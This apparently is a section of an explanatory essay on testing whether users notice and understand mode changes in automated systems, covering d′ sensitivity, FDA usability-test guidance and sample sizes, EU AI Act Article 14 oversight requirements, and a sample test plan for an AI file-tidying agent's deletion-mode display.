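Even if safety is the only goal, overseers' beliefs about the system matter, because overseers are there mainly for situations the designer didn't predict, and nobody can guide people to the right action in those. For a single, predictable hazard, it is reasonable to care only about what drivers do, such as whether they keep their hands on the wheel. The software that put Fiat Chrysler's cars into park, for example, worked without the driver's understanding.

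### Noticing real changes and imagining others

A fair test of a display has to include periods in which the mode stays the same, and measure how often people wrongly report a change. Otherwise, people could do well by reporting a mode change every minute, since they would catch every real one.

Suppose testers try two displays. For each one, there are 20 periods with a mode change and 20 without, and after each period the user says whether the mode changed:

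| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes detected | 12 of 20 (60%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| False alarms | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.53 | 1.29 |

Sensitivity measures how well people separate change from no change, whether or not they tend to say "yes". The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where the hit rate is the share of changes detected, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% gives zero, and smaller proportions give negative numbers. For display A, d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. For display B, d′ = 1.04 − (−0.25) = 1.29. Someone who is just guessing scores about zero.

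Display B's users catch five more changes than display A's, but partly because they say "yes" more readily. If display A's users said "yes" often enough to also catch 85% of the changes, the standard model behind d′ predicts that their false-alarm rate would be about 31%, still below the 40% for display B.

A designer might still choose B, which results in five fewer missed changes but six more false alarms. That choice is reasonable if a missed change could kill someone and a false alarm only makes people glance at the screen, but less so if they react to a false alarm by grabbing the steering wheel or pricking a finger unnecessarily.

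Whether this trade-off is worthwhile also depends on how often the mode changes in actual use. Suppose it changes in one period out of 100, and people respond at the same rates as in the test. Over 10,000 periods, users of B would miss 15 changes instead of 40, but they would have 3,960 false alarms instead of 990, or about 119 extra false alarms for each extra change caught. With that many false alarms, many users would probably stop paying attention.

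Testers would also need far more than forty periods per display to tell whether either one is better. The two values of d′ differ by about 0.25, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.65, so chance could easily explain it.

### Rehearsing with the finished device

The procedure for testing medical devices is more established. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers test the final design with the people who will use it. The guidance isn't legally binding. The FDA revised it in August 2026, but the agency's expectations for these tests did not fundamentally change, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

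The test has to cover every *critical task*, a task that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. Responding when an insulin pump leaves automatic mode would be an obvious candidate. The test also has to cover rare situations in which a mistake would be dangerous.

The FDA wants at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Children and adults are separate groups, and so are professionals and lay users. People whose illness affects their eyesight or their hands should take part if they are likely to use the device. The manufacturer's own employees should not take part unless they are the device's only users, which is rare. The book chapter *What is an appropriate sample size?* says that other countries' regulators set no number if they rely on the international usability standard, IEC 62366.

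Test conditions should resemble real use, including dim light, distractions or several alarms at once where these are likely. If most buyers will get no training, participants should get none. If buyers will be trained, participants should get the same training and then wait at least an hour before the test, or a day or more if forgetting could be dangerous. The instructions should be within reach, but the tester shouldn't tell anyone to read them.

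Participants should not think aloud in this final test, because people don't narrate what they do at home, though thinking aloud can help in earlier tests. Kim and colleagues had the Gothenburg drivers think aloud. This suited their aim of understanding errors, but describing the car's behaviour may also have made the drivers pay more attention to it.

Observers record mistakes and also close calls, in which a participant makes an error but recovers before it does harm. They then interview each participant with neutral questions. The interviews are essential for detecting mode confusion because some participants don't notice their own errors, and others make no errors but describe a screen that nearly misled them.

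The FDA gives a hypothetical example of how observing users and interviewing them work together. Three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. In the interviews, they explain that the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no mistake say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again, and the error disappears.

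In another example, people skip a disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and know the risk, but say, "that's just not how I do it." As with Plum and Shi's driver, one can learn that they understood only by talking to them. The FDA accepts that a better display would probably not help here.

The FDA recommends open questions for checking knowledge that users don't show through their behaviour in a short test. For example, to find out whether a pump user knows that Manual mode calls for a finger-prick reading, a tester could ask "How would you work out your next dose?" Asking "Do you need a finger-prick reading now?" would give the answer away.

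The guidance also requires a manufacturer that responds to a serious error with extra training or a clearer manual to show that the change works. The manufacturer may discount an error caused by something artificial in the test, but if it has to do this often, the test was probably too unlike real use.

### What 15 people can show

If a share *p* of all users would make a certain error, the chance that at least one of *n* participants makes it is

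1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 15 participants, this gives:

| Share of users who would make the error | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|
| 30% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

A test with 15 people will reveal most of the common errors but miss most of the rare ones. An error that one user in ten makes has about a one in five chance of not appearing in the test.

If none of the 15 people in a test makes the error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no errors. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of users make the error, a manufacturer would need to test 299 people and see no errors.

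The FDA describes the test as mainly a way to find problems and their causes, and says its purpose is not to measure how often they occur. It bases the figure of 15 participants on a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, in which 60 people with different levels of experience used one piece of software. Random groups of 15 found an average of 97% of the known problems and never less than 90%, while some groups of five found only 55%.

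But the "known" problems were those that people had run into during the study. A problem that affects one user in 100 had a better than even chance of affecting none of those 60 people. The FDA warns that people differ widely in how likely they are to meet a given problem.

Random sampling can also leave out the people who most need testing. If one user in ten has poor eyesight, there is about a 21% chance that a random group of 15 includes none of them. Testers should recruit such people deliberately, as they must to fill the separate groups the FDA calls for.

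Comparing two displays takes more people than finding problems in one. Suppose a new display cuts the share of people who misunderstand the mode from 40% to 20%. With 15 people per display, a typical result would be six misunderstandings against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study would need roughly 80 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size. Several of the redesigns described earlier were tested on far fewer people, so their disappointing results don't rule out a useful benefit.

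### First use, later use and rare events

The FDA recommends a single session for a public defibrillator, because a bystander gets only one attempt. Participants may use a device with a learning curve several times. The tester should then record each attempt separately because, as in the take-over studies, later attempts can make the average look better than the first result.

A display that people use every day needs testing with new users, who may not know what a message means, and with people who have used it for a month, who know the message but may no longer notice it. It also needs testing with users who return after half a year without the device or the mode, a group that is easy to forget. Testing all three takes months, which may be one reason Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found so few long-term studies.

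Rare events are harder to test because repeating them makes people expect them. A driver who has had seven take-over requests in 40 minutes expects an eighth. A mode change can completely surprise each person only once, so the evidence has to come from many people who each meet one unexpected change, not from forty trials with one person. Repeated trials are still useful for measuring d′, but the result applies to people who are watching for a change.

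Some conditions are impossible to reproduce in a laboratory. The FDA gives the example of a home dialysis machine, since testing it in a conference room may not show how people use it at home. Another is a pump alert at three in the morning. The only convincing way to find out whether people wake up and understand it is to trigger it while they are asleep.

### Following up after release

If one user in 1,000 makes a dangerous error, a test with 15 people will almost certainly miss it, but about 100 of the first 100,000 customers will make it. The fault in Fiat Chrysler's gear selector became apparent this way, through customers' crashes.

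Manufacturers can look for earlier signs in the records of mode changes and button presses that many devices already keep. Repeatedly pressing a button that does nothing, as with the Level 3 buttons in Gothenburg, or reversing a mode change within seconds suggests that the user expects something the device won't do. Like any record of behaviour, these don't show what the user believed.

Complaints and accident reports help explain some cases of mode confusion, but only those that somebody noticed. The FDA considers it inadequate to rely on users' own accounts of how they use a device at home, because they can be incomplete or wrong. A manufacturer could also hold short interviews with randomly chosen customers, or have the device occasionally display one question after a mode change, such as "Will the agent ask before it deletes a file?" If the question appeared often, users would treat it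 as another alert to dismiss.

When a manufacturer changes an interface because of such problems, the FDA recommends a new test of the changed parts. Testers should still watch participants use the new version, but they should also show them the old one and ask whether the change would prevent the error and whether it might cause a different one.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law will require some AI systems to allow effective human oversight. The text of the AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 14* page applies to "high-risk" systems and lists what the people assigned to oversee them must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act doesn't say how to check this, but most of the abilities would be possible to test:

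| What overseers must be able to do | One way to test it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Plant a fault and see whether they find it |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on AI output | Include plausible wrong answers and count how many they accept |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask what a result means and what it leaves open |
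| Decide not to use the system, or override it | Include cases where overriding is right and cases where it is wrong |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Have them stop it, then ask what state it is in |

Article 14 doesn't mention modes, but nobody can monitor or safely stop a system without knowing what it is doing. The system's supplier must build oversight measures into it or identify measures for the organization that uses it to carry out.

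For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate. A second person helps less if both people look at the same misleading display, because they may make the same mistake.

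The requirement to keep overseers aware of overreliance is the hardest to check. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, discusses how hard it is to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects design and context as causes of overreliance. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" might make overseers aware of overreliance without changing which outputs they accept. Counting the errors they accept tests the result that matters, but Article 14 requires only that they be able to remain aware.

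These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some systems for recruiting staff or marking exams. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment in July moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. A coding agent would not normally be in either group.

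The German standards body DIN published a draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August, with public comments open until 7 October 2026. DIN says it contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. Until the standard is final, suppliers have no settled European method for proving that overseers can do what Article 14 lists.

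Carmakers are in a similar position on mode awareness, for which Plum and Shi know of no established, standardized measure. Van der Ploeg and colleagues tried approaching the problem through ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design doesn't cope with the situation. Mode confusion fits that description well because it can happen without any failure in the car. The standard helps engineers decide which situations to examine, but they still have to choose how to measure what the driver understood.

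### A short test for untrained users

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that tidies people's files, and a new display tells users whether the agent will ask before it deletes anything. The company could test the display as follows:

1. **Decide what counts as success.** For each mode, write down what the agent may do, what the user has to do, and which mistakes could cause serious loss. Here, the worst is believing that the agent will ask when it won't.

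2. **Recruit likely customers.** Find at least 15 people in each distinct group, including people with poor eyesight and people who seldom use computers, and nobody from the company. To show that the new display is better than the old one, recruit about 80 people for each and assign them at random. Each person should use only one display, because the first would teach them about the second.

3. **Give them what a customer gets.** If that is a welcome screen, show the welcome screen and nothing more. Don't say that the test is about modes.

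4. **Give them something else to do.** Have them sort copies of realistic files while answering occasional messages, so that the display has to compete for their attention.

5. **Change the mode once, unexpectedly.** Let the agent go from asking to not asking in the way it would in the real product, and have it start on a folder that the user wanted to keep. Record whether the user notices before the first deletion, after it, or not at all.

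6. **Then hide the screen and ask.** "What can the agent do now without asking you? What would change that? What do you need to do? How sure are you?" Count the people who were wrong and sure. Include a comparison group whose mode never changes and ask them the same questions, to find out how many people imagine a change.

7. **Talk about what happened.** Ask neutrally why they acted as they did. Someone who knew about the new mode and let the agent continue needs a different remedy from someone who thought it would ask.

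8. **Bring them back after a month of ordinary use.** Repeat the test with a different change. People who understood the display on the first day may have stopped looking at it.

9. **Fix the display and test it on new people.** If the final version produces no serious errors among 15 people, the company can say that it found none, but not that fewer than one user in ten would make one. After release, it should look for deletions that customers immediately undo and ask some of them what they had expected.
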